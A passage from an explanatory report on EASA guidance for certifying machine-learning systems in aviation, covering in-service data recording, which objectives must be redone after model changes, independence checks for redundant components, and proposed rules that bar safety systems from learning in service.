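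EASA also asks developers to record data in service and to set metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that design assumptions still hold. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue while it operates. Continuous recording is useful for audits because a log that saves data only around alarms would contain no silent runs to sample. The paper suggests updating the original safety analysis with in-service data to see whether safety margins have shrunk.

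For changes to an approved model, EASA specifies which objectives the developer must meet again and which can rely on earlier work:

| Change | Work required again | Earlier work still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Use at another airport | Data collection, performance evaluation | Validation of requirements |
| Different task, such as detecting drones | Nearly everything | Very little |
| Newer training software | Training and performance evaluation | Collected and labeled data |
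| New onboard computer | Implementation, performance on that computer | Training and its evaluation |

The monitoring and recording objectives apply again after each of the four changes. If a developer fine-tunes a network for a new or adapted task, all the training and implementation objectives apply again.

Where a design relies on redundant, independent components, EASA's paper suggests checking that their errors are uncorrelated, which bears directly on the probability that they fail together. A retrained network has new errors, so an earlier check would no longer be sufficient. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that showing the correlation is low enough can take almost as much data as measuring joint failures directly.

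EASA (2026) consulted on a proposed Issue 3 of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. A separate EASA proposal, NPA 2025-07, would introduce detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposed framework would prevent safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Under that rule, each retrained network would be a separate release, so a team would know when to restart its counts.
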